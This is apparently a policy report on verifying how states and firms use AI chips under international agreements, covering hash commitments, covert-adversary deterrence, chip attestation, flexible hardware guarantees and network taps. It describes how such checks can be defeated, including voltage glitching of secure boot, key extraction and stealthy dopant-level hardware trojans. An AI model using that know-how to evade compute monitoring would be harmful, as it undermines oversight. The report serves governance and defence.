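# Designs for verifying AI compute use: trade-offs between simplicity, speed of deployment and resistance to state adversaries

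## What is to be verified, between whom, and the four goals that compete

Verification of AI compute use means checking what the owner of a large number of AI chips does with them, without relying on the owner's word. ("Compute" means computing power.) The problem resembles arms control. A government that restrains its own AI industry while a rival secretly presses on gives up an advantage and may get no safety in return, so rivals are unlikely to sign a limit that neither can check.

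Chips are a better target for verification than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy and hide. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, sellers can withhold advanced chips, and the amount of arithmetic chips perform can serve as a rough measure of what a model can do. Production is also concentrated. One manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

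Some rules already use compute as a measure. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are basic arithmetic steps such as additions and multiplications. Ansari compared the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States and found that all three relied on figures that companies report about themselves, with no independent technical means of checking them. Self-reporting may be enough for a regulator that can use subpoenas and courts, but it is not enough between two rival states.

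### Inside an AI data centre

The basic unit is the AI chip, usually a graphics processing unit (GPU), which performs many simple calculations at once. GPUs sit on trays beside ordinary processors, and the trays slide into racks. One widely used rack design, NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, holds 72 GPUs, 36 ordinary processors, and nine trays of switches that connect every GPU to every other. According to *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026), each GPU can exchange up to 1.8 terabytes a second with the others in the rack.

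Links between racks are much slower than links within a rack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a fleet in which each GPU had 400 gigabits a second for traffic to other racks. That is 50 gigabytes a second each way, roughly a twentieth of the speed within the rack. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a 150-megawatt data centre whose builders chose a different rack layout mainly to double that figure to 100 gigabytes a second.

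These links between AI servers make up the backend network. A second, slower network, the frontend, connects the servers to everything else. It carries prompts and responses. *The Life of a Token* (2026) also lists incoming training data, outgoing saved copies of the model, and logging and management traffic. Operators already keep the two networks apart for performance reasons. In the standard NVIDIA layout that *DualPath* (2026) describes, a server with eight GPUs has eight backend connections of 400 gigabits a second and one storage connection that is no faster than each of these. The specification of NVIDIA's *DGX Vera Rubin NVL72*, a newer rack, lists 144 backend ports of 800 gigabits a second and 18 two-port frontend adapters of 400, so its frontend also has at most an eighth of the backend's capacity.

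*Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (2025) describes a single backend network that connects more than 100,000 GPUs in several neighbouring buildings. The GPUs share the capacity of the links between buildings. If every GPU sent data to another building at full speed, the demand would be 2.8 times what those links could carry.

Training, the process that creates a model, needs all this. Each group of chips works through its own portion of the data and calculates how the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, should change. Before the next step, the groups must pool their corrections so that every copy of the model stays the same. This creates dense traffic from all chips to all others, which *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026) contrasts with a conventional data centre, where customers send requests and servers answer. Inference, the use of a finished model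 to answer prompts, looks more like the conventional pattern. The chips that share one copy of the model exchange data constantly, but they may all sit in one rack, and the frontend carries mostly text, with a thousand-word answer taking up only a few kilobytes.

Training and inference are not cleanly separated in practice, which makes verification harder. Developers now do much of their training by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives scores and adjusts. The attempts are inference. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a four-week reinforcement-learning campaign that used about 10,500 GPUs and produced over 100 million attempts. For every GPU updating weights, between 3.9 and 5.4 were running inference. An observer who sampled a few racks there would mostly have found a model answering prompts, even though the site was being used to train a new model.

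### Provers, verifiers and their claims

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, borrow two terms from computer security. The Prover runs the data centre and wants to show that it follows the rules, and the Verifier checks whether it does. The Prover may be a company, or a government that answers for the companies on its territory. The Verifier may be a rival state or a treaty body. In a deal between two powers, each plays both roles, so each has a reason to ask only for checks that it could accept at home.

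The difficulty of verification depends on what the Prover claims. The narrowest claim is that a set of chips only runs inference. To test it, the Verifier needs evidence that no training took place, and the figures above show why a brief look at the workload is not enough. A stronger claim is that the chips serve only approved models. To test that, the Verifier must be able to distinguish between models that have different weights but give similar answers.

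A third claim is that training stayed under a limit, which takes precise measurement to verify. A GB300 rack is rated at 360 quadrillion operations a second. Thirty racks running at a third of that speed would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations in about 32 days. Those racks hold 2,160 GPUs, about 2% of a cluster of 100,000, so a Verifier whose estimate of the cluster's total work was uncertain by 2% could miss the entire run. Partly for this reason, Baker and colleagues confine their analysis to "large-scale" use, by which they mean thousands of high-end chips working for several months. They warn that small violations may fall within the margin of error of some instruments.

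The broadest claim is that the Prover has declared all its compute use. Baker and colleagues divide the task of verifying it in two. The Verifier has to establish that declared uses are what the Prover says they are and obey the rules, and that there are no other uses, whether on spare capacity in a declared data centre or in an undeclared one.

Even perfect checks inside declared data centres provide no evidence about hidden ones. Suppose a Verifier would catch 95% of violations in declared data centres but has only a 20% chance of finding a secret one. A state that wanted to cheat would build a secret one, so the agreement would have only a 20% chance of catching it. Baker and colleagues state the general rule that a verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part. Finding hidden sites requires other tools, such as chip registers, satellite and infrared images, electricity records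 and espionage. The UN Scientific Advisory Board also notes that smugglers can divert chips before they are installed under supervision, and that developers can rent capacity in a country outside the agreement. Estimates of hidden compute matter most for deciding the order in which states should deploy their checks. Most designs in the literature cover only declared data centres and leave the search for hidden ones to others.

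No verification scheme establishes whether a technical rule serves its purpose, a question Baker and colleagues leave open. Even if a Verifier confirms beyond doubt that a model's training took fewer than a given number of operations, the model may still be dangerous.

### Hash commitments

The Prover's records contain trade secrets, customers' data and perhaps military work, so the Verifier cannot take a copy. Instead, nearly every scheme has the Prover hand over a hash commitment, a short digital fingerprint of the data that the Verifier can later use to check whether the data have changed.

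A hash function turns data of any length into a number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, turns the word "hello" into a fingerprint of 64 characters that begins 2cf24dba. The fingerprint of "Hello" begins 185f8db3 and has no visible relation to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from its fingerprint, or to construct two different files with the same fingerprint.

Suppose a model answers a prompt on Monday with the single word "hello". The Prover stores the answer and sends the Verifier only its fingerprint. A month later, the Verifier picks that record for inspection. The Prover produces it inside a secure room, where a machine recalculates the fingerprint. If the Prover has altered even one letter, the new fingerprint won't match the one the Verifier received. In practice, the Prover would add a long random number to a record this short before hashing it, because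 otherwise the Verifier could hash every word in the dictionary and see which one matches.

A commitment lets the Verifier detect later changes to a record, but it doesn't show that the record was true in the first place. A Prover who commits to a false log on Monday will still pass the comparison a month later. The Verifier therefore needs either some control over how the fingerprint is created, such as a device outside the Prover's control that calculates it from the traffic on a cable, or a way to test the record afterwards by rerunning the declared work. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, sketches a combination in which hardware that both sides find credible generates the commitments, and the later tests run in a neutral data centre that both sides guard. He adds that the Verifier may have secrets too. A test of a model's knowledge of biological weapons itself contains such knowledge,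 and a Prover who sees the test in advance can prepare the model to pass it.

### Who might cheat

How good a check must be depends on who is trying to beat it. Ansari separates commercial actors, well-resourced groups that are not states, and states. In comparing designs, these become a firm under domestic audit, a smuggler, and a state with the best cyber capabilities in the world. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND report, uses a five-step scale of attackers that quantifies the differences between them. RAND designed the scale for the theft of AI secrets, so the table matches it only loosely to treaty cheating.

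| Adversary | Rough resources | Likely methods | What a check has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm under domestic audit | Its own engineers and full access to its own machines | Changing firmware, disguising workloads, exploiting flaws in licence checks | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
| Smuggler | About ten experienced specialists, several months, up to $1 million | Reading secret keys from a chip's power draw, upsetting its checks with voltage spikes | Make cheating cost more than compliance |
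| State with top cyber capabilities | About 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion for one operation | Rewiring individual chips, planting a flaw in a whole production run | Ensure that tampering leaves traces which inspectors can find |

In the last row, Ansari's standard for treaties is evidence of tampering, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, rather than hardware that nobody can break. A state laboratory can open a chip and edit its circuits, but he considers it implausible that any state would do this to thousands of chips one by one. He sees a flaw introduced during design or manufacturing as the more serious danger, because it would spread to every chip without further effort.

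That standard only makes sense if the cheat cares about exposure. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary, meaning one who is willing to cheat but does not want anyone to notice. Aumann and Lindell added this category in *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2010), and they thought it suited much of business, politics and diplomacy. Before then, the field mostly worked with two kinds of opponent. A "semi-honest" one follows the protocol but tries to learn more than it should. A "malicious" one may do anything, and protecting against it is resource-intensive.

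The paper's definition uses a number ε between 0 and 1, called the deterrence factor. If an adversary's strategy succeeds in cheating with probability p, the honest parties must detect it with probability at least ε × p. The requirement depends on p because someone who cheats only once in 100 times gives the others only one chance to catch them. One of the paper's protocols provides this guarantee with little computation. The sender prepares several scrambled copies of a calculation, and the receiver opens all but one at random to check them. A sender who has corrupted one copy escapes detection only if the receiver leaves that copy closed. With three copies and a similar precaution for the inputs, ε is one half. With ten, it is about nine tenths. Verification schemes that recheck a random sample of a data centre's work use the same idea.

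Aumann and Lindell leave it to the adversary to weigh the risk against the benefit. In its simplest form the weighing is an inequality. Cheating does not pay when

chance of detection × cost of exposure > gain from cheating.

If a secret training run is worth 10 units to a state and the state would lose 100 if exposed, a detection chance above 10% is enough to deter it. If the other parties would respond weakly, so that the state would lose only 20, the Verifier needs a detection chance above 50%. If the state would lose less than 10, no verification technology can deter it. The required detection chance therefore depends on the response that diplomacy can secure, so engineers cannot ensure deterrence alone.

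The inequality assumes that a cheater who is caught keeps the gain. This is realistic for AI, because a trained model is a file and getting caught does not erase it. Aumann and Lindell also define a stronger guarantee, under which a detected cheater learns nothing, and compare the weaker one to letting a captured bank robber keep the money.

The longer an illicit run lasts, the more chances the Verifier has to catch it. A check with a 5% chance of catching the run on any one day has a 79% chance of catching it within 30 days, if each day's result is independent of the others. The results are not independent if a state has found a flaw in the check by practising on copies of the equipment, because it can use the same flaw every day.

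The covert model fits a state that has signed a treaty better than it fits a smuggler. Someone who already holds contraband chips in a country that will not prosecute has little to lose from exposure, and only hardware that will not run for them would stop them. The model also assumes that detection produces a clear verdict, but equipment breaks, and a state that knows its opponent sees a dozen harmless mismatches a month can pass off a violation as another one. Baker and colleagues suggest a ladder of responses to ambiguous findings, from a request for clarification through a focused investigation to a temporary halt of the cluster.

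### Four goals and how to measure them

Designs for verification compete on four counts, and the terms "fast" or "robust" mean little until one says what to measure.

Speed of deployment is the time from a political decision until a scheme covers a stated share of the world's large-scale AI compute, not just until a prototype works. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that adequately hardened features inside AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop. Ansari cites the same research for a further four years until enough of the world's chips would have them, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Owners could add a retrofittable device to chips and buildings they already have, which avoids the wait for chips to be replaced.

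The use of mature equipment can be judged part by part, by checking whether each part is already manufactured in quantity or exists only as a drawing. Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a version of the technology readiness scale common in engineering, which runs from 1 for a bare concept to 9 for a system in regular use. The highest-rated mechanisms, such as billing records, power meters and physical inspection, mostly monitor from outside. The ones he considers most necessary for a treaty, including meters on the chip and cryptographic proof of how a model was trained, are at level 2 or 3 and have no working prototypes. These are one author's ratings based on published work, and he used the more cautious figure wherever sources disagreed.

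Operational simplicity covers the number of devices per rack, the staff at each site, the computing time lost and the frequency of false alarms. Published requirements for a retrofit also limit its price relative to that of the chips. False alarms deserve more attention than they tend to get, because a system that checks a million pieces of work a day and wrongly flags one in a million will raise about one false alarm a day.

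Resistance to adversaries is the probability that a scheme detects a violation by an opponent of a given grade. It also includes protecting the Prover's secrets from the Verifier. The Verifier supplies the monitoring equipment, which is installed where the Prover keeps those secrets, and may be as capable of stealing them as the Prover is of cheating. The Prover's own security service will never approve a design that lets model weights leak to a rival state, even if the design catches every violation.

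These goals conflict. Suppose two states want assurance within months that a data centre serves only approved models. The quickest option is confidential computing, a security feature of recent NVIDIA chips that runs a program in a protected area and signs a statement of what ran. The chips are already in production, the data centre needs no new parts, and the UK AI Security Institute, the company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have together shown that such methods can test a model without revealing it. Harack thinks confidential computing is probably good enough for commercial models, but he would not rely on it against a determined attempt by the United States or China. CNAS notes that commercial versions of these features are not generally designed to stop a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware, which a Prover state has.

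The states could harden the chip, which would take the years counted above. They could instead surround the existing chips with devices that each side has vetted and that check one another's results, which avoids the wait but requires more equipment and guards and creates more occasions for dispute. Or they could accept the weaker check for now. Experts disagree even about how long hardening the chip would take. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates for state-proof verification in hardware ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to a judgment that it is impossible.

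## Design studies of verification built into the chip

Everything a Verifier might want to know about an AI workload passes through the chips that run it, including the weights, the data and every instruction. A device elsewhere in the data centre captures only part of this, so someone has to infer the rest. Many studies therefore propose designs that collect the evidence inside the chip. These designs raise the question of whether anyone can harden a chip against the state that owns it, which divided the UN board's experts.

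### Weight snapshots and random inspections

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a design that much of the later work builds on. A large model does not fit into one chip's memory, so the training software gives each chip a piece of the weights. At random moments, the chip's firmware, its lowest-level software, would pause the work, copy that piece to the Prover's own storage and compute a hash commitment to it. The hash would stay in memory that only the firmware can write to, or go to a server that the Verifier trusts. The timing has to be random because a Prover who knew the schedule could swap in harmless weights just before each copy.

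The Prover would also keep a transcript of every training run, with the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the weights. When an inspector finds a hash on a chip, the Prover has to supply the weights that match it and a transcript that leads to them. The two sides then rerun parts of the recorded training to check that it produces those weights. A piece of a model contains millions or billions of numbers, all of which depend on the earlier training. Shavit thought it plausible that no Prover could invent an innocent history ending in exactly the same numbers, but treated this as an open problem.

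A Prover with unlimited physical access could disable the logging, so inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, on site or at a neutral location. They would check each serial number, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. If a fraction q of the Prover's chips carry evidence of an illegal run, inspecting n of them finds at least one with probability

1 − (1 − q)^n.

If 314 chips in a fleet of 100,000 H100s, NVIDIA's leading AI chip in 2023, work on the run at full speed for a year, they perform 9.9 × 10^24 operations, just below the EU's threshold. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of the 314 will have at least one from the past 30 days, so q is about 0.3%. Inspectors then need about 770 inspections over the year for a 90% chance of catching the run. For a run 13 times as large, they need only 60. For one the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's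 model of 2020, they would have to examine about 24,300 chips, nearly a quarter of the fleet.

Shavit also estimated how many inspections would be needed worldwide. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of about 10^25 operations would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had in 2021.

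The conditions behind these figures are hard to meet. Snapshots taken before a run passes the limit do not prove a violation, since the Prover could have stopped there, so the 90% figure applies only to runs of at least twice the limit. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, which firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Shavit accepted that some chips would therefore have to go without logging, which is a large concession because about 2% of a large cluster can be enough for an illegal run.

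The scheme also needs firmware that chipmakers do not offer. Harack, Trager and colleagues call the scheme the main inspiration for much of their own work, but they set it aside because of this requirement in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative.

### Trusted execution environments and remote attestation

Chipmakers do already sell a related feature, confidential computing. Engineers call the protected area in which it runs a program a trusted execution environment, and the design is meant to keep out even the machine's owner and operating system. Remote attestation is the procedure by which somebody elsewhere checks what is running inside:

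1. The manufacturer puts a private key into the chip and publishes the means to check signatures made with it.
2. When the chip starts, a feature called secure boot checks that the manufacturer has signed the firmware and blocks anything else.
3. The firmware hashes the program that the operator loads, and the chip signs the hash.
4. The Verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program which both sides have read in advance.
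5. Both sides send in encrypted data that only this program can open, and receive only the agreed result, such as a pass or a fail.

Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, are extending the procedure to training. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the processors use built-in keys to sign a record of the code and data that the operator loads. An auditor who receives the full logs can then confirm how a model was trained.

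Attestation covers only the work that the Prover chooses to attest, so the Prover could run a secret job on the same chips with the feature switched off. Baker and colleagues suggest making secure boot permanent so that the chip would issue a certificate for every job. The firmware would then have to recognise a model's weights in memory even when the Prover has disguised them, which they list as an unsolved problem.

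Verification also depends on keeping the private key secret, because anyone who extracts it can sign false statements on an ordinary computer. An attacker may not need the key. Petrie and Aarne describe how someone can replace the firmware and disturb the chip's power supply just as secure boot checks the signature, so that the check wrongly succeeds. Designers can make this harder by repeating the check.

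The security record of such features is mixed. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke a highly certified Intel security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's products of this type. But publicly known ways to bypass secure boot on iPhones now work only on phones that haven't been updated for years. Chip designers can evidently improve security when they prioritize it, but AI chip makers compete on speed. Hardware security experts told Baker and colleagues that manufacturers are reluctant to sacrifice performance for security and seldom invite leading outside laboratories to attack their products.

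Until recently, scale was a further obstacle. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne found that NVIDIA's confidential computing worked on a single server, while large training runs need thousands of chips. Ansari reported a similar limitation in April 2026, relying on a source from 2025, but in January 2026 NVIDIA had presented the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that encrypts the links among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. VentureBeat described it as the first platform to offer confidential computing across a whole rack. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) reported that sales were planned to start in the second half of the year.

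A rack is only a small part of a training cluster. NVIDIA is helping to set up a site in Japan with 27,500 Rubin GPUs, enough to fill about 380 such racks. To attest a training run across all of them, the racks would have to verify one another's state as parts of one system. NVIDIA has presented a method for joining several machines, but its engineers still list attesting dozens of different devices as a single unit as a challenge. Covering more hardware also does not make it more resistant to physical attack. Encrypted links protect against an attacker who taps the cables, but not against one who opens a chip and extracts the key.

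### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, uses a small separate processor, sealed in a secure enclosure with the AI chip, to check how the chip is used. ARIA, a British government agency that funds speculative research, commissioned the main studies. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a version in which this "guarantee processor" sits between the AI chip and the outside world. The processor's design is public so that each side's experts can search it for hidden functions.

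Suppose a Prover has promised to keep a training run below 10^25 operations. Before the run, the operator declares which chips will exchange data. Each guarantee processor generates an encryption key and shares it only with the declared partners, so an undeclared chip that receives the traffic cannot read it. During the run, each guarantee processor counts the operations its AI chip performs. The guarantee processors then exchange signed counts, add them up and issue a certificate that the total is below 10^25. The Verifier does not learn the exact total or anything about the model. A stricter version would stop the run at the limit, which raises the question of who controls the power to stop it. Petrie and colleagues suggest that changes to the rules could require the approval of several states.

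The strongest form puts the guarantee processor on the only path by which data can enter or leave the AI chip, an arrangement called an interlock. The interlock records the chip's inputs and outputs, so nobody has to trust what happens inside the chip. However, it must keep up with very fast traffic. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting everything an H100 exchanges over its fastest links would take computing power equal to about 3% of the chip's own. Their rough guess is that AI developers would accept a cost increase of 1–2% in ordinary circumstances, 5% if regulation required it and 20% if political leaders strongly backed the scheme.

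How strong the enclosure has to be depends on whether it supports a claim about past work or a promise about the future. For a claim about past work, it only needs to be tamper-evident, since a covert adversary will not break a seal that an inspector will examine. A promise about the future has to hold even against a state that openly leaves the agreement and does not care about broken seals. For that case, Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure wall containing a fine mesh of conductors. If someone cuts the mesh, the device erases its keys and can destroy the AI chip, for example with a surge from a charged capacitor.

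Cooling makes a secure enclosure difficult to build. An AI chip gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, so air or liquid must pass through the enclosure without leaving an opening for a probe. Repairs are also difficult, because for security nobody should reopen the enclosure. A larger enclosure is quicker to design, but the more chips it holds, the sooner one of them fails. Petrie and Aarne found only four devices with the highest rating under the American standard for such enclosures, and these protect cryptographic processors. Nobody has publicly broken them, but Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best existing enclosures. The cost per device is unknown, and it matters most because a cheat would have to open many devices.

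Some versions would not require a new AI chip. An operator could instead replace the network card, which connects a server to the backend network, with one that contains a guarantee processor. Modern network cards already include programmable processors and encryption hardware, and Amazon fits network cards of its own design to NVIDIA's racks. Such a card handles traffic between racks but not the much heavier traffic within a rack, so it offers less evidence than an interlock around each chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated that engineers could design and test one flexHEG version in less than two years and then retrofit it. The prototype that Petrie and Aarne mention measures power draw and does not sit on the data path.

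### How the comparative studies rate these options

Baker and colleagues sort verification into six layers, each of which could in principle check a whole agreement alone. One is security features in the chip, two are outside devices (network taps and sensors for quantities such as power draw), and three rely on people (whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence). They judge that security features in the chip give the clearest view of what the chip does and could leave the smallest margin of error, but also pose the most severe security problems, because the same hardware has to do the work and report on it. A flaw in the AI chip may mean replacing the chip itself, rather than just a separate monitoring device. Replacing four million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion at $30,000 each.

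Harack and colleagues reach a similar view, distinguishing existing features from ones that would have to be invented. They consider existing confidential computing one of two workable routes to verification. In this route, the Prover's own chips produce hash commitments that a neutral data centre later tests. They think new features inside the chip face obstacles with "no obvious solution". The other workable route places new hardware in the network, which they think might take as little as several months of concentrated work. They judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort.

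Ansari rates readiness more strictly, and his scale shows how much depends on the opponent:

| Option | Readiness according to Ansari | Main weakness against a state |
|---|---|---|
| Weight snapshots with training transcripts | Needs research; no working prototype | The Prover can tamper with the logging or train on exempted chips |
| Attestation with commercial features | Near-term; needs engineering but no basic research | The features do not protect the GPU from physical attack |
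| Attestation strong enough for a treaty | Needs research | The private key must survive in the hands of a hostile owner |
| FlexHEG | Needs research | A state can probably break existing enclosures, at an unknown cost per chip |

The studies define "on-chip" verification differently. Baker and colleagues classify flexHEGs as network taps because the guarantee processor is a separate device, while Ansari treats them as part of the chip's hardware. A low rating for on-chip verification therefore does not always cover the same equipment from one study to the next. The studies agree that the commercial features are nearly ready for use between parties that trust the manufacturer and do not expect a physical attack, but that nothing inside the chip is ready for use between hostile states.

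### The wait for new chips

A finished design would help only once enough chips contained it. Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years for manufacturers to add new hardware to all the leading AI chips. Using data from the research group Epoch AI, they estimate that another 2.7 to 3.9 years would pass before older chips stopped being useful for training the most advanced models. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work, which overlaps with the estimate based on the CNAS research.

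The same report, dated April 2025, sets 2027 as the target for large-scale deployment, because the data centres that companies build between 2025 and 2030 may still be in use when the most dangerous systems arrive. The most optimistic estimate for new hardware inside the chip is the end of 2028, which misses that target, so Petrie and Aarne emphasise retrofits strongly.

Old chips become less important only because companies keep buying so many new ones. An agreement that limited the building of data centres would slow those purchases, so the states that most needed the new chips would wait longest for them to replace the old ones. These states could shorten the wait by scrapping old chips or moving them to permitted uses under guard, but either would be very expensive.

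### Why rivals cannot trust each other's silicon

The other problem would remain even if every chip in the world contained the new features. A Verifier would still have to believe that the chips worked as described in the published design, and that nobody had added anything to them.

Harack and colleagues explain why inspection cannot establish this. An advanced chip has tens of billions of transistors across dozens of layers, and nobody knows how to image them all without destroying the chip. It is also impossible to prove that two chips are identical, so finding no problem in one does not rule out a problem in another. Inspectors could watch the chips being made, but designers such as NVIDIA and manufacturers such as TSMC guard their methods closely, and their governments consider those methods a matter of national security.

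Random sampling can catch a cheat who has to alter many chips. If 1% of the chips were altered, inspectors who destroyed 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. At $30,000 per chip, the loss would be $9 million, which the parties to a treaty could afford. But Harack and colleagues point out that a single altered chip may be enough for some purposes, such as stealing data from inside a protected group of chips, and sampling offers almost no defence against that. Sampling also works only if the inspectors recognise an altered chip when they take it apart.

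An experiment in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2013) undermines that assumption by changing a circuit without adding or moving any part of it. Transistors depend on dopants, small amounts of other substances that the manufacturer mixes into the silicon. The researchers altered the dopants in a few existing transistors and left the wiring as it was. Threatpost quoted their finding that the change resists most detection techniques, including detailed optical inspection and comparison with a chip known to be good. One of their test cases was the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors.

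That choice of target matters for attestation. Chips use random numbers to make encryption keys, and a generator with a hidden flaw can produce keys that its saboteur is able to guess. Signatures made with those keys would still look valid. The result applies to most methods of inspection but not all, and in an extended version Becker and colleagues (2014) noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware trojan in practice. Under a treaty, however, the Verifier needs positive evidence that the chip is clean, and the experiment ruled out one of the more obvious ways to get it.

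Each country's suspicions depend on who made the chips. If China had to check American data centres full of NVIDIA chips, it would fear that the chips gave false reports. If the United States checked Chinese data centres with the same chips, it would have less reason to doubt the reports, but China would fear a hidden means of spying on the chips or shutting them down. With Chinese chips the positions would be reversed, so no choice of supplier satisfies both countries.

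Nuclear arms control faced the same difficulty with far simpler electronics, but it had some successes. Until 1987 states verified their nuclear agreements unilaterally, largely by satellite. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty then allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to place inspectors and equipment on each other's territory. Harack and colleagues describe a purpose-built device that let the United States confirm that missiles leaving a Soviet plant complied with the treaty. Its developers had started work years before the treaty was signed.

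Warheads were harder to verify. To confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead or its plutonium, an inspector has to measure radiation, and the measurements can reveal the warhead's design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative. Their solution was an "information barrier", an instrument that would take the measurement and show only a green or red light. The owner needed proof that the instrument leaked no secrets, and the inspector needed proof that the green light was genuine. Each had reason to distrust electronics that the other had supplied or kept overnight. Engineers built and demonstrated prototypes, but no treaty has yet relied on such an instrument to identify a warhead, and negotiators have mostly counted missiles and launchers instead.

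That outcome suggests that mutual trust in a measuring device takes years to build, even when the device has one simple task. An AI chip is far more complex and changes with every product generation. Politics also contributed to the outcome, so it does not prove that the engineering is impossible.

The most promising technical answer is to keep the part that both sides must trust small. For the guarantee processor, Petrie and Aarne suggest a public design, scans of randomly chosen specimens, and three processors from different manufacturers that vote on each result. Harack and colleagues add that the two sides could make simple verification chips together in older factories, where the methods are less secret and the chips are easier to inspect. Neither idea works for the AI chip itself, so several later designs treat that chip as untrusted and monitor it from outside.

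### Features that already ship

Supporters of verification built into the chip reply that manufacturers are developing part of the technology anyway. Cloud customers want to protect their data and AI companies want to protect their weights, so manufacturers have a commercial reason to improve secure boot, encryption and attestation. Baker and colleagues note that NVIDIA, Google and Huawei have all built or announced forms of confidential computing, so chip designers in both the United States and China are working on it.

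Petrie and colleagues describe how early use of these features could lead to a treaty. Companies would first adopt them to protect their models, with locks, seals and cameras providing most of the physical security. Governments would then require them for exported chips, where they could also be used to check a chip's location. Years of operation would expose the worst flaws. If the great powers later decided to limit AI, they would open the designs to each other's experts, take some chips apart and use the system as a stopgap while they built a better one. This approach avoids a long wait for a perfect chip, but it depends on governments and companies choosing compatible designs before any treaty exists.

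The reply is convincing on speed but does not resolve the problem of trust, since wide commercial use does not show that a chip is free of a flaw planted by a state. The case for using these features anyway is that an agreement need not rely on them alone. If deterrence required a detection chance above 50%, attestation with a 30% chance of catching a violation would not be enough by itself. Adding a second check with the same chance would raise the total to 51%, provided the two fail independently.

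That condition limits which second checks are useful. If the second check relies on the AI chip's own counters, or on power readings that its firmware reports, one hidden flaw can defeat both checks. Harack and colleagues therefore propose running confidential computing in parallel with separate network hardware, so that a state would have to compromise two products with different makers and different keys.

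## Design studies of taps on the network at the edge of the data centre

A secret AI workload is of little use to its owner until the results leave the data centre. Several designs therefore monitor the cables that connect the AI chips to the outside world and leave the chips themselves alone. A network tap copies the traffic on each cable, and a device sends hash commitments of the copy to the Verifier. The Prover must later be able to explain the traffic behind any commitment the Verifier picks.

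*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya, describes the whole process from tapping the cable to reaching a verdict. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published it in June 2026 as a draft, and Cankaya invites experts to find its mistakes. The paper assumes the hardest case, in which the Prover and the Verifier are rival states with the best cyber capabilities in the world, each acting together with all its companies. The equipment should take weeks or months to deploy, work with existing AI chips and cost less than 10%, ideally less than 1%, of what the monitored hardware costs.

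Cankaya puts the taps on the frontend network because the backend is much faster, tolerates less delay and mostly carries intermediate numbers that mean little without the prompts and answers. Guards and inspectors make sure a group of servers has no other connection to the outside. For inference, the group can be as small as a few hundred chips. Training needs either a closed group as large as the whole cluster or more taps on the backend, which would probably have to sample the traffic instead of copying all of it.

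### From a prompt to a verdict

Suppose a customer asks a chatbot to summarise a contract. The prompt arrives over the frontend network, and the servers' summary leaves by the same cable. The tap copies both, along with the other traffic on the cable, such as other customers' requests, file transfers and engineers' remote sessions. It divides this stream into groups of packets, the small units in which networks send data, and calculates a hash of each group without separating one request from another. A single hash may therefore cover the end of the summary and the beginning of another customer's answer.

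The tap sends the hashes to the Verifier over an optical fibre, and a splitter on the fibre gives the Prover an identical copy. The Prover recalculates the hashes from its own record of the traffic to check that the tap has sent nothing else. Both sides record the arrival times themselves, because the tap could hide a message in the last digits of a timestamp. The Prover keeps the plaintext (the traffic that was hashed) and writes a manifest listing which hashes belong to which piece of work.

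Some weeks later, the Verifier picks hashes at random and sends its choice over a one-way link into a sealed evaluation room inside the Prover's data centre. The Prover supplies the matching plaintext, the manifest entries and the technical settings of the original computation. Each party has its own computer in the room. Each computer hashes the plaintext and compares the result with the commitment. It then reassembles the prompt and the summary, and reruns the declared model to see whether it produces the same summary. Finally, it checks the computation against the rules, for example whether the model is on an approved list and whether the answer helped with a forbidden use.

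The computers compare their verdicts, and a message leaves the room only if they agree. If they find no violation, the message contains just the hashes that the Verifier picked. If they find one, the message can identify the hashes of the suspicious data without revealing the data itself.

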